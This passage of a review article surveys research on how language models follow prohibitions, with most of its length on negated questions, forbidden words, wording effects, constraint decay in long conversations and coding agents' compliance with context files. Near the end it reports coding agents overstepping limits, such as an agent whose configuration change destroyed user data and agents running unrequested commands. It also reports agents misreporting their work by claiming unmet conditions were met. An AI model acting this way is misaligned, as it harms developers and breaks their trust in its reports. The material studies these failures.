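Suppose Madrid and Paris score 10 and 6 after the original question and 8 and 7 after the negated one, so Madrid still wins. With β = 2, the targets are 6 and 8, and Paris wins by 2. The method picks the smallest β, starting from 1, that gives an alternative a large enough lead. The required lead is larger when the model was more confident in its original answer. The model then learns to match these targets, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

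After Gemma 3 12B was trained this way on one of the six benchmarks, the share of changed answers rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on held-out questions from that benchmark and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five. More than 97% of the changed answers were still of the right kind.

A common form of preference training changed even more answers, 99% or more, but at most about half were of the right kind. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers kept answers of the right kind but made the model repeat the same few. A test that counted only changed answers would have ranked the preference training first. Yoon and colleagues applied the new objective to negated questions, not to prohibitions within longer requests, so its success is narrower than these figures might suggest. The average score on four general benchmarks, including IFEval, fell slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%.

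### The pull of a forbidden word

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested one of the simplest prohibitions, a ban on one word. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Rana found errors in the first version of the paper and reran every experiment, so the revised figures replace the earlier ones.

Each of the 2,500 prompts has a single natural one-word answer, such as "Paris" for "The capital of France is ___" or "beans" for "Spill the ___". The model had to answer in exactly one word, with and without a sentence forbidding the natural answer. It answered each prompt 16 times with the ban, for a total of 40,000 answers.

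Rana's measure of the pull towards the forbidden word, P₀, is the probability that the model's answer begins with that word when nothing forbids it:

*P₀ = Σᵥ P(v) × P(the word ends after v)*

The sum runs over the ways of writing the word, such as "Paris" and "PARIS". The second factor prevents "Parisian" from counting as "Paris". Rana then fitted a curve for the probability *p* that an answer contains the forbidden word despite the ban:

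*p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)*

| Pull, P₀ | −2.95 + 2.76 P₀ | Predicted violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.95 | 5% |
| 0.5 | −1.57 | 17% |
| 1 | −0.19 | 45% |

The observed rates roughly follow the curve. They were 5.4% where P₀ was below 0.2, between 14% and 22% in the three middle ranges, and 43.9% where P₀ was at least 0.8. Individual prompts scatter widely around these averages, so P₀ predicts the failure rate much better for a large group of prompts than for a single one.

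The ban worked more often than not, even on prompts where the model's probability of giving the forbidden word without it (P₀) was at least 80%. The rate over all prompts means little, because Rana deliberately chose prompts with a wide range of P₀.

The test is also harsher than most real requests. A model that can't say "Paris" has no good one-word answer to a question about the capital of France, so it must break the ban or answer badly. If someone asks which shares to buy and rules out energy companies, the model still has thousands of acceptable choices.

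### Where the ban takes effect

Rana went on to compare the 624 prompts on which the model's most likely answer broke the ban with the 1,876 on which it did not. If P₁ is the probability of the forbidden word under the ban, then P₀ − P₁ is how much the ban lowered it:

| Pull without the ban | Reduction in successes | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ below 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.41 |
| P₀ at least 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.19 |

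The negative number means the ban made the word more likely. Some of the gap between successes and failures follows from how Rana defined them, because the word can hardly be the model's answer unless P₁ is high. Averaging over both groups, weighted by the number of prompts, avoids this problem. On average, the ban lowered the probability by about 0.56 where the pull was strong. Where the pull was weak, it made almost no difference and may have raised the probability slightly.

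The model attended more to the forbidden word, such as "Paris", than to "Do not" in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes, so this pattern cannot explain why some bans fail. The first version of the paper did not include a count of how often its proposed signs of failure also appeared in successes.

Failures and successes separate late in the model. Rana estimated the forbidden word's probability after each of the 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, by treating the internal state there as if it were final. The probability stayed near zero until layer 21. For prompts with a strong pull toward the word, it then rose to about 0.94 in both groups without the ban. With the ban, it ended at 0.86 in failures and 0.22 in successes.

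In the last layer, the feed-forward network raised the forbidden word's logit more in failures (12.4) than in successes (9.7), and attention lowered it less (0.8 versus 1.2).

To test for a causal role, Rana reran 250 of the prompts containing a ban and, one layer at a time, swapped in the internal state from the run without the ban at the position where the answer begins. Swaps in layers 0 to 17 had almost no effect. Swaps in the last layers raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 in successes and lowered it by up to 0.15 in failures.

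The early result suggests that the ban reaches the answer position only in the later layers. The figures for the last layer are less informative, because replacing the final state must reproduce the probabilities of the run without the ban. The 0.38 therefore just measures how much the ban had lowered them. The fall in failures also depends on the choice of prompts. Rana sampled equally from each range of P₀, so prompts with a weak pull, where the ban tends to backfire, made up about a fifth of the failures in this test, compared with a tenth of all failures.

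### Does naming a word make a model use it?

Users often hear that they shouldn't name what they want a model to leave out, because naming it will make the model produce it. The idea comes from the finding in psychology that people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, reported a similar rebound in nine open models, several of them small or old. Their prompts told the model not to mention a word and followed this with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They measured the rebound as how much more probable the word was after a short addition than after the longest ones. This comparison can't separate the effect of banning a word from the effect of mentioning it, since a word mentioned only in passing might also become less probable with distance. One of the larger models, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little rebound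 or even the opposite.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compared banning a concept with plainly mentioning it by measuring how well the concept could be recovered from the models' internal states. Recovery was best after a plain mention, weaker after an instruction to suppress the concept, and far weaker when the prompt left the concept out. Bans thus leave a trace of the concept, but they did not consistently activate it more than plain mentions did.

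In Rana's figures, the ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes. The model failed on about 41% of the prompts where the ban raised the probability and 22% of the rest. In another 39.9% of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1 but not enough to keep the word out, and in the remaining 32.9% the probability changed little. Priming occurs, but most failures look more like the result of a ban that is too weak.

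These percentages measure the net effect of the whole instruction. Naming "Paris" could raise its probability while "do not" lowers it by more, and the percentages would then not show the priming. Isolating the priming would require comparing this ban with one that doesn't name the word, such as "do not mention any cities". Rana suggests such wordings but did not test them.

The word game Taboo provides a more practical test. A player gets others to guess a target word by describing it without using any of a list of closely related words. In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), two open models wrote descriptions for 194 Italian cards. When the prompt left out the forbidden words, only 25 to 34% of the descriptions happened to avoid them. When the prompt listed them as forbidden, Gemma 3 4B avoided them in 91.2% of its descriptions, and GPT-OSS-20B did so in 72.2% without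 reasoning and 97.4% with it.

Listing the forbidden words greatly improved compliance, even though they were the most natural ones to use, so naming them did more good than harm. Unlike Rana's prompts, the cards allow many other good answers. Vasileva's models also nearly always avoided a banned word when that was the only constraint.

Candussio and colleagues also tried to suppress the forbidden concepts inside Gemma without naming them in the prompt, but only 55.7% of the resulting descriptions complied. This doesn't show that naming the concepts is better in general, because the method may have been a weak way to suppress them.

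*Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026), a case report on automated writing, appears to support the popular advice. In its more persuasive example, a note on removing a product from a bid mentioned the product five times, and the model wrote that the bid did not require it, which raised a question the customer had never asked. The report also found that 25 of the 26 faults remaining under its final prompt were of the two kinds that the prompt named and described, both faulty ways of opening an answer. This is weaker evidence because the prompt named those two kinds after they had survived earlier fixes, so they would probably dominate whether or not naming them did any harm.

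### Positive and negative wording

A fairer test of wording keeps the requirement the same and changes only how the prompt states it. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off. The models were asked to answer 100 short questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, three times for each wording. The results exclude two Gemini models that almost never complied.

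| Wording, where N is the number of words | Answers with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |

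Negative wording often did worse, but two of the negative versions did about as well as the positive one. In a further round, "Use no word count except N" did worst, at 18.7%. Five people judged whether each of the original six wordings required exactly N words. For every wording, at least 90% of their judgments were "yes", so the instructions were understandable, if sometimes awkward.

Zhan and colleagues then tested two longer positive sentences on nine of the models. "Answer using exactly N words" scored 54.9%, and "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" scored 36.7% despite containing no negation. "Avoid using any number of words other than N" scored 33.8%. Much of the apparent penalty for the "avoid" instruction may therefore come from its length or the position of the number rather than from the word "avoid".

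Another constraint required using a given keyword exactly once. In six models, compliance fell from 77.4% with positive wording to 55.3% with a direct prohibition and 44.3% with "avoid". Most failures under "avoid" came from leaving the keyword out. Across seven models, the share of answers without it rose from 22.8% to 58.9%, while few answers used it more than once. The models seem to have responded to an instruction not to use the word any number of times other than once as if it banned the word. Naming the word in a negative sentence made the models omit it more often, which is the opposite of what priming would predict.

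The effect also depends on the task and the model. When the answer had to be in a strict data format, "avoid" scored highest, at 20.6%, compared with 13.1% for the positive wording. On the keyword test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with negative wording, whereas GPT-4o mini did far worse. These results give little support to a rule that users should always avoid negatives.

Zhan and colleagues tested indirect ways of stating a requirement, whereas "no energy companies" excludes something directly. Most comparisons of ordinary prohibitions and requirements are also hard to interpret, because people usually forbid things the model would otherwise do. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found over 99% compliance when a constraint matched how the model would have written the code anyway, and much lower compliance when it didn't. The paper suggests that "use X"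 is easier to follow than "do not use Y". But its experiments did not state the same constraint both ways, so the prohibitions may have failed because they went against what the model does by default.

### "Dividend rather than growth"

The dividend request names both what the user wants and what they don't want. So does an instruction that Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) give robots in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, which is to put any food except the chips on a plate. Before special training, a leading robot model succeeded on 2.6% of tasks with such exclusions. Picking foods at random would probably have worked better, so the model seems to have gone for the excluded object. After training on exclusions paired with permitted actions, the success rate was 88.45%. However, robot models learn mostly from positive commands, so their initial failure is weak evidence about chatbots.

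"Dividend-oriented" may make the exclusion easier to follow because it gives the model an alternative to promote. If Rana's results carry over, the main risk is the model's tendency to favour growth shares, which seems considerable judging by the default portfolios in the investment experiments. Mentioning growth would add a smaller risk.

That remains a hypothesis, because Rana tested only one small model, on single-word answers. A list of shares involves several choices, and the model must avoid a kind of company rather than a word. Whether a reply uses the word "growth" doesn't determine whether it recommends growth companies, so making the word more likely may not affect which companies the model picks.

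A direct experiment would ask the same model for five US shares in four ways: with no preference, "dividend-oriented", "not growth-oriented", and "dividend-oriented rather than growth-oriented". If "not growth-oriented" produced more growth companies than no preference, the instruction would have backfired. If the fourth wording produced more growth companies than the second, the user would do better to leave out "rather than growth-oriented".

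## Experiments on long conversations and long tasks

In later loss, a model respects a constraint at first and then breaks it. To measure this, testers have to separate the effect of the conversation's length from the effect of what the user asks along the way.

### Requests split over several messages

The best-known experiment in this area spreads each request over a whole conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took 600 requests from existing benchmarks and cut each into pieces. The first piece gives the general aim, and each later piece adds a detail. One arithmetic problem starts with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The user mentions only later how many snowballs Jay makes in an hour and how many melt.

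GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Fifteen models attempted each request ten times in three forms: the original wording, all the pieces listed in one prompt, and the pieces spread over a conversation. GPT-4.1's average scores out of 100 were typical of the stronger models:

| Task | Original request | Pieces in one prompt | Pieces over a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
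| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were on average 39% lower when the request was split into pieces over a conversation than when it was given in its original form. Listing the same pieces in one prompt lowered scores by only about 5%, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

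Laban and Hayashi attribute most of the drop to unreliability rather than lower ability. They define a model's aptitude on a request as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversations, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability more than doubled. These measures exaggerate the contrast between the two changes because four of the six tasks are scored only as right or wrong. On those tasks, a model that succeeds on a request eight times out of ten and one that succeeds twice both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100.

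The models often proposed a full answer before they had the details, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on that answer when the details arrived. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into two messages was enough to cause the problem, and splitting it further made little difference.

The model doesn't have the full request at the start, so this is not quite a test of whether models forget a constraint. It is closer to a conversation in which a user asks for five shares, gets a list of growth companies, and only then mentions dividends. The results also depend on the type of task. When the two GPT-4o models translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, their scores did not fall, probably because they could add to the translation without revising it.

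Other researchers have found similar drops. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about 60% of their one-prompt performance on four of the tasks. Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the new baseline as giving the model all the pieces of a task in one prompt, and the original drop would have been about 36% against that baseline.

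*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) ran a similar test on systems that look up documents before answering, and at least one model kept nearly all of its single-prompt performance. Some of the other systems did worse as soon as the question became a series of clues. Others found the right documents but failed to use them over the conversation.

### Fifty turns under the same constraint

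*SEQUOR* tests more directly whether models stop following a constraint later in a conversation. It has 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. The constraints, such as "All responses must be snarky", come from real conversations. The user states a constraint and then asks a series of everyday questions, and a judge model checks every reply. A reply passes only if it meets all the constraints in force at that point.

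Across 11 models, accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first and last turns when the user gave one constraint in the first turn, and by 38% when the user gave three. When the user started with one constraint and added two more along the way, accuracy fell by 63%, but this figure compares replies under one constraint with replies under three. In a fairer comparison, between conversations with all three constraints in force, accuracy was lower when the user had introduced them one at a time, so spreading them out seems to make them harder to follow.

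The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single constraint and 40% when constraints accumulated. Most of the others were open models, several of them small.

When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the program dropped the oldest messages, so the model may never have seen the constraint it was supposed to follow. Dropped messages can't explain every decline, because accuracy also fell by 27% in a version where the user had stated every active constraint within the previous 15 turns.

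### Bullet points and an incident number

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compared how well models follow requirements and prohibitions over a long task. Across 4,416 trials, twelve models investigated a simulated fault in a web application. In the second turn, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required it to start with "STATUS:", include the incident number INC-08453, and end with a fixed tag. The other five banned bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however".

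The user then gave the model a few specific tasks, followed by repeated messages telling it to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked that report against the rules. The experiment used separate conversations for each of these turns, usually 30 per model and condition.

The experiment had three arms. The first had only the three tools needed for the investigation. The second added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. The third replaced the cloud-computing descriptions with ones of similar length about monitoring equipment, to separate the effects of length and content. This arm included only two models.

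The table gives compliance in the arm without added descriptions:

| Model and rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3, no bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| Qwen 3.5, no bullet points | 60% | 37% | 30% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| Nemotron 120B, no bullet points | 77% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 50% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B, no bullet points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
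| Mistral Large 3, incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron 120B, incident number | 37% | 83% | 77% | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5, closing tag | 47% | 23% | 40% | 40% | 43% | 33% |

Mistral's fall from 73% to 33% is too large to attribute to chance. With 30 trials at each depth, the 95% confidence intervals are about 56 to 86% and 19 to 51%. But all the trials repeat one scripted scenario, so they don't show how long conversations go in general.

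Gamage concludes that models become less likely to obey prohibitions as a conversation goes on but keep following requirements. The rule-by-rule results, which exist for only four models, support a narrower conclusion. Compliance with the bans on headers, the first person and "however" never fell below 87% in any of the four, and compliance with the ban on code blocks fell substantially only in Mistral. Gemma broke the bullet-point ban twice in 363 trials. Qwen usually left out the required closing tag even at turn 5, and Nemotron became more likely to include the required incident number as the conversation went on.

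For the other eight models, only the share of reports that broke at least one rule is available. Without the added descriptions, this share was higher at turn 25 than at turn 5 for seven of the 12 models, lower for three, and unchanged for two. GPT-4o mini broke at least one rule in every report at both turns.

The final request also encourages bullet points, because it is for the full timeline, the order of events and the affected components, which many writers would put in a list. The policy allowed numbered lists, but a single bullet in the report counted as a violation. A later report may also be longer because it has more findings to cover, and Gamage did not adjust for length. "However" and "I" are less natural than bullets in an incident report, so the model may have followed those bans partly because it had little reason to break them.

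A run without the rules would help show whether the model's default tendency to use bullet points grows over the conversation. If reports at turn 25 of that run contained more bullet points than reports at turn 5, the tendency would have grown, and the ban's effect might not have weakened.

Repetition may also have helped the model follow the requirements. Once it has written "INC-08453" in several replies, it can copy the number from its own text. A reply without bullet points gives it nothing comparable to copy, but one that uses them gives it a format to imitate. Gamage acknowledges both possibilities and suggests testing them by replacing the earlier replies with perfectly compliant ones.

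Gamage's explanation is that the model pays less attention to the policy as other text accumulates. Gamage inferred this from the answers, since the companies' interfaces do not expose attention weights. Gamage also describes the formatting rules as structurally identical to more serious ones, such as a ban on revealing passwords, but did not test any of those. Models may follow the more serious rules more reliably, because safety training also teaches them not to reveal secrets.

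### One comment per function

Coding agents often write thousands of lines in one session under instructions they read at the start, usually from a context file. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, followed one simple rule from such a file: begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked".

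The experiment covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions. Without the instruction, the agent never wrote the comment, so every comment in the other sessions was a response to the rule. McMillan varied four features of the context file, mostly with the model Sonnet 4.6:

| Feature | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
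| Position of the rule | Five positions from top to bottom | 61.8% to 67.7% |
| Number of files | One, two or four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in a second file | Absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically reliable. A further analysis found evidence that the length and the contradiction had no effect. The experiment could not rule out differences of up to about six percentage points for the position and the number of files.

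The number of functions the agent had already written mattered more. With each further function, the odds of including the comment were about 5.6% lower on average. Odds are the probability of compliance divided by the probability of a violation. If the agent complies 80% of the time, the odds are 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. For the next function they are

*4 × 0.944 = 3.776, and 3.776 ÷ (1 + 3.776) = 79.1%*

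so the probability falls by less than one percentage point. After ten more functions, the odds are 4 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 2.25 and the probability is about 69%.

The actual decline was less steady than this. When the task was to add a login system, compliance dipped and then recovered, with no overall trend. When the task was to build an analytics page, the odds of compliance fell by about 17% with each function. In that task's component files (reusable parts of a page), the comment appeared on 98% of functions that were among the first three the agent wrote, compared with 14% of those from the 16th onward. The rate stayed high throughout in the files for whole pages and layouts.

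About two-thirds of the sessions with the rule had at least one omission, and in half of those the first omission came by the fourth function. After that omission, the agent still complied 55% of the time, so it had not simply forgotten the rule. It failed to comply on 28% of functions in sessions where it had explicitly acknowledged the rule.

McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data rather than setting out to test it, so the finding needs independent replication. The trend was in the same direction in a second project and with Opus 4.6, but all the models came from one company. The task also had a large effect. The agent included the comment in 71.3% of functions when building the analytics page but only 45.1% when reorganising a sidebar.

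This result also limits Gamage's conclusion about requirements. "Begin with this comment" is a requirement, and compliance with it declined even though each compliant function left an example for the agent to copy.

### Restating the constraint

Laban and Hayashi tested the obvious remedy, repeating the constraint, in two ways on four of their tasks. In one version, the user repeated every earlier piece in each new message. In the other, the user repeated all of them once, in an extra message at the end.

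| Model | Pieces in one prompt | Conversation | Repeated in every message | Repeated once at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

Both versions helped, but neither worked as well as a fresh prompt. The final reminder did better, though in a real conversation nobody knows which message will be the last. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it and paste the result into a new conversation. The user should check that text first, because any constraint missing from it will also be missing from the new conversation.

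Gamage recommends restating prohibitions before compliance drops below 50%, which happened after an estimated 10.6 turns for Mistral and 7.1 for Qwen. Gamage claims in the abstract that this restores compliance, but didn't test it in any of the three arms. By the time compliance falls to 50%, the model is already breaking the rule in half of its reports. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval for Mistral of 5.0 to 16.7 turns. Qwen's estimate doesn't hold once the tool descriptions are added, since its compliance was then only 10% at turn 5.

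McMillan suggests having the software show the agent the rule again during the session and checking the code automatically afterwards. The reminder is untested, but an automatic check would reliably catch a missing comment.

### Why compliance falls

Distance from the instruction is one possible cause of the drop in accuracy. The best evidence for this comes from *SEQUOR*, where average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level when the user replaced a constraint with a new one, even late in the conversation. Models can therefore follow a recent constraint in a long conversation. But accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than at the start, which distance alone doesn't explain.

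It also doesn't explain the results when the last message repeated the complete request. The model still scored 14 to 18 points lower than when it received the same pieces in a fresh prompt. The main difference was the earlier conversation, which included the model's own premature answers.

This points to competing content as a cause. A list of growth shares earlier in the conversation could influence the next list even after the user has repeated the word "dividend". In Gamage's experiment, the content of the added text seemed to matter more than its length. The cloud-tool descriptions increased failures by 12.7 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.3 points in Llama 3.3 70B. The monitoring descriptions were somewhat longer, but they reproduced only 38% of the increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama. However, both increases were small, and there is no rule-by-rule data for either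 model.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models are capable enough but misjudge what the user means. Their method for correcting these misjudgments significantly reduced the drop. This is compatible with the competing content explanation, because a model that guesses the user's intention too early adds its wrong guess to the conversation.

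A constraint can also disappear when software summarises a long conversation to save space. If the summary includes "five US shares" but leaves out dividends, the model no longer has the dividend constraint to follow. Summarising can't explain Gamage's results, because the longest conversations, at about 35,000 tokens, fitted easily into the models' context windows. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested models before and after this kind of compression, but it measured their use of earlier evidence rather than their compliance with constraints. One small Qwen model recovered much of its lost performance after compression, while Claude 4.5 Haiku got slightly worse. Compression can therefore remove distractions as well as useful information.

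A model may treat a later request as replacing an earlier one. For example, it may take a request for a detailed report as permission to use whatever format suits a report. Models also make the opposite mistake and keep following a request that the user has changed. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compared conversations in which users clarified, rejected or revised something with single prompts containing the same final request. Models performed worse in the conversations, and the loss could persist or grow as the conversations went on. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) also tested conversations of up to seven turns in which the user added details, revised them or switched to a different task.

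Automatic reminders could make this second mistake more common. If a user asks for dividend shares and later switches to growth shares, software that keeps repeating the first request will push the model towards listing dividend shares.

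## Observations and case reports from systems in use

In thousands of projects, coding agents work under rules that developers write in context files such as AGENTS.md. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents' work in real projects reflects those rules. They collected 621 versions of context files and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes to a project's files) from 268 public repositories (shared project folders). GitHub Copilot, Claude Code or OpenAI Codex made each commit while a known version of the context file was in force.

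### Turning instructions into scripts

A language model first extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files. Voria and colleagues kept an instruction only if the file stated it directly, it called for a concrete action, and the changed files could show whether the agent had complied. "Run the linter" fails the last criterion because running a linter, a program that checks code for likely errors, may leave no trace in the files. These criteria left 6,552 instructions. That count is probably too high, because in a manual check of 84 files, the model applied the last criterion correctly 85% of the time, and most of its errors were keeping instructions it should have excluded.

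Each remaining instruction needed its own script. For a rule that method names must use camelCase, as in "totalPrice", the script would check the method names in the changed files and return pass or fail. A second model wrote ten candidate scripts for each instruction and ten test pairs, each with one invented commit that obeyed the instruction and one that broke it. Voria and colleagues accepted the best script if it passed at least two of the ten pairs and another script also passed at least 60% of the same pairs. They had planned to require exact agreement between scripts, but scripts almost never agreed exactly in a pilot run. With the looser requirement, they obtained scripts for 4,123 instructions.

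A script ran on a commit only if the commit changed a type of file that appeared in the script's test pairs. Without this restriction, a rule about names in Python code would count as obeyed whenever an agent edited a settings file. About half of the scripts never ran because no commit qualified. The other 2,053 produced 18,594 verdicts.

One researcher then read 94 of the accepted scripts and found that 67 (71%) correctly implemented their instruction. The most common fault was treating an example as the rule. If a context file illustrates a naming convention with the file name "user_login_test", a faulty script may accept only that name, which makes compliance look too low. Other errors inflate compliance, because 62% of the accepted scripts return a pass when a commit contains nothing relevant, and the file-type filter removes only some of those commits. Voria and colleagues could not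 determine the net effect.

### Rules that agents always or never follow

Agents' average compliance rate per instruction was 59.8%, but few instructions had a rate near that. Of the instructions, 54.4% were followed in every commit checked, 37.3% in none, and the other 8.3% in some.

Small numbers account for part of this split. Half of the instructions had three suitable commits or fewer, and about a quarter had just one, which can only give a rate of 0% or 100%. But the split remains among instructions with at least five commits, 86.2% of which agents followed always or never. If agents had a 60% chance of obeying any instruction in any commit, independently each time, five commits would all get the same verdict only about 9% of the time:

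*0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ = 0.088*

Voria and colleagues describe compliance as all or nothing, but their method could produce much the same pattern. A script that checks for the wrong file name will fail every commit. If the 2,053 scripts are wrong as often as the 94 in the sample, about 590 are faulty, a large number next to the 766 instructions that agents apparently never followed. The scripts also check whole files rather than only the lines an agent changed, so an old violation can count against every later commit that changes the file.

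Some of the instructions that agents always followed may only ask for what agents do by default. Voria and colleagues, unlike McMillan, did not test agents without the instructions, so they could not rule this out.

Compliance varied with the subject of the instruction. The table shows the larger categories and security:

| Subject of the instruction | Instructions evaluated | Average compliance | Median compliance |
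|---|---|---|---|
| Building and running the software | 62 | 69.9% | 100% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% | 100% |
| Security | 18 | 58.6% | 98.7% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% | 100% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% | 0% |

Agents followed instructions on implementation details more often than those on testing. This was the only difference between categories that stayed statistically significant when Voria and colleagues required at least three or five commits per instruction. Development process, which includes conventions for commit messages and branches, had the lowest average of the categories in the table, but the evidence for that gap is weak because only seven of its 50 instructions had five or more commits.

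Average compliance was 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Copilot's lead over Claude Code held up in the stricter tests, but it is small. If one instruction is drawn at random from each agent's set, the probability that Copilot's has the higher compliance rate is only 15 percentage points greater than the probability that Claude Code's does. The two agents' context files also contain different instructions, for different projects and programming languages, so the gap may not reflect a difference in how well the agents follow instructions.

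### What the commits leave out

The script sees only the committed files, so it records compliance even if an agent broke a rule and then fixed the code after the developer complained, or the developer fixed it by hand. Voria and colleagues used only commits with strong signs of an agent's authorship, such as a dedicated bot account, but these signs don't show how much a person corrected before the commit. An agent's first attempts may therefore have complied less often than the reported rates suggest.

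The sample also excludes private projects, where companies may write and enforce their rules differently. The study measured compliance for only 13.8% of the 14,902 candidate instructions. The rest were too vague, left no trace in the files, had no acceptable script, or concerned files that no agent changed. Security instructions, which are among the most important, were also among the hardest to turn into scripts, so the study has little evidence on them.

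### Complaints in session logs

Session logs preserve some of the corrections that don't appear in commits. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions that developers had shared publicly for episodes in which the developer objected to what the agent had done. GPT-5.4 proposed 29,896 episodes, and a second pass with the same model discarded those that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two people reviewed a random 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

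The most common complaint, found in 38.3% of the episodes, was that the agent had violated an explicit constraint. In one episode, the developer wanted a minimal change to let a single database column hold empty values, and the agent turned it into a full migration. In others, the agent kept asking for confirmation after being told not to, or marked tasks as done without the approval the developer required.

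The 38.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't mean that agents violate 38.3% of constraints. Violations made up a smaller share of complaints in code editors than in command-line sessions (32.3% against 49.5%), but they were more frequent per message, at roughly 4.3 per 100 user messages against 2.5. These rates come from multiplying each share by the number of complaints per user message, which was 0.132 in editors and 0.051 at the command line. The comparison is rough because a single command-line message often hands over a larger task.

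The counts also depend on what qualifies as a complaint. *SWE-chat* (2026), the source of 5,785 of these sessions, uses a broader definition, and Tang and colleagues cite its finding that users pushed back in 41% of turns. In one of its examples of pushback, a user points out a data field that the agent overlooked, which is a correction but doesn't necessarily mean the agent violated a constraint. In a clearer violation, a user asked for an edit to a README file and the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. *Wink* (2026), which examined agent runs that users had marked "Dislike", has a category called "Did Not Follow Instructions" that covers both ignored constraints and excessive explanation.

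Tang and colleagues' category may also be too broad. Their main example concerns a developer who wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent changed the cloud configuration in a way that, according to the developer, destroyed existing user data, and then proposed another change that would have deleted the user accounts again. Tang and colleagues classify this as a violation of an explicit constraint, yet they write that the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss became visible. The developer's first complaint arguably stated the constraint, but the first deletion broke no instruction in the published extract.

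Most violations caused no lasting damage, judging by the figures for all complaints. In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust, and just 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. Some complaints fit the pattern of relabelling. In about 6% of all episodes, the agent violated a constraint and also misreported its work, for example by claiming to have met a condition when the conversation showed otherwise.

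Tang and colleagues attribute 73.7% of the constraint violations to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. They attribute 4.9% to a default that overrode the constraint, as when an agent added checks for unusual inputs to a script that the developer wanted to keep minimal. These labels are uncertain. Two people agreed on the cause in only 65% of sampled episodes, and the model that labelled the full set matched their final decisions 72% of the time. The largest category is also the one used when no more specific cause fits.

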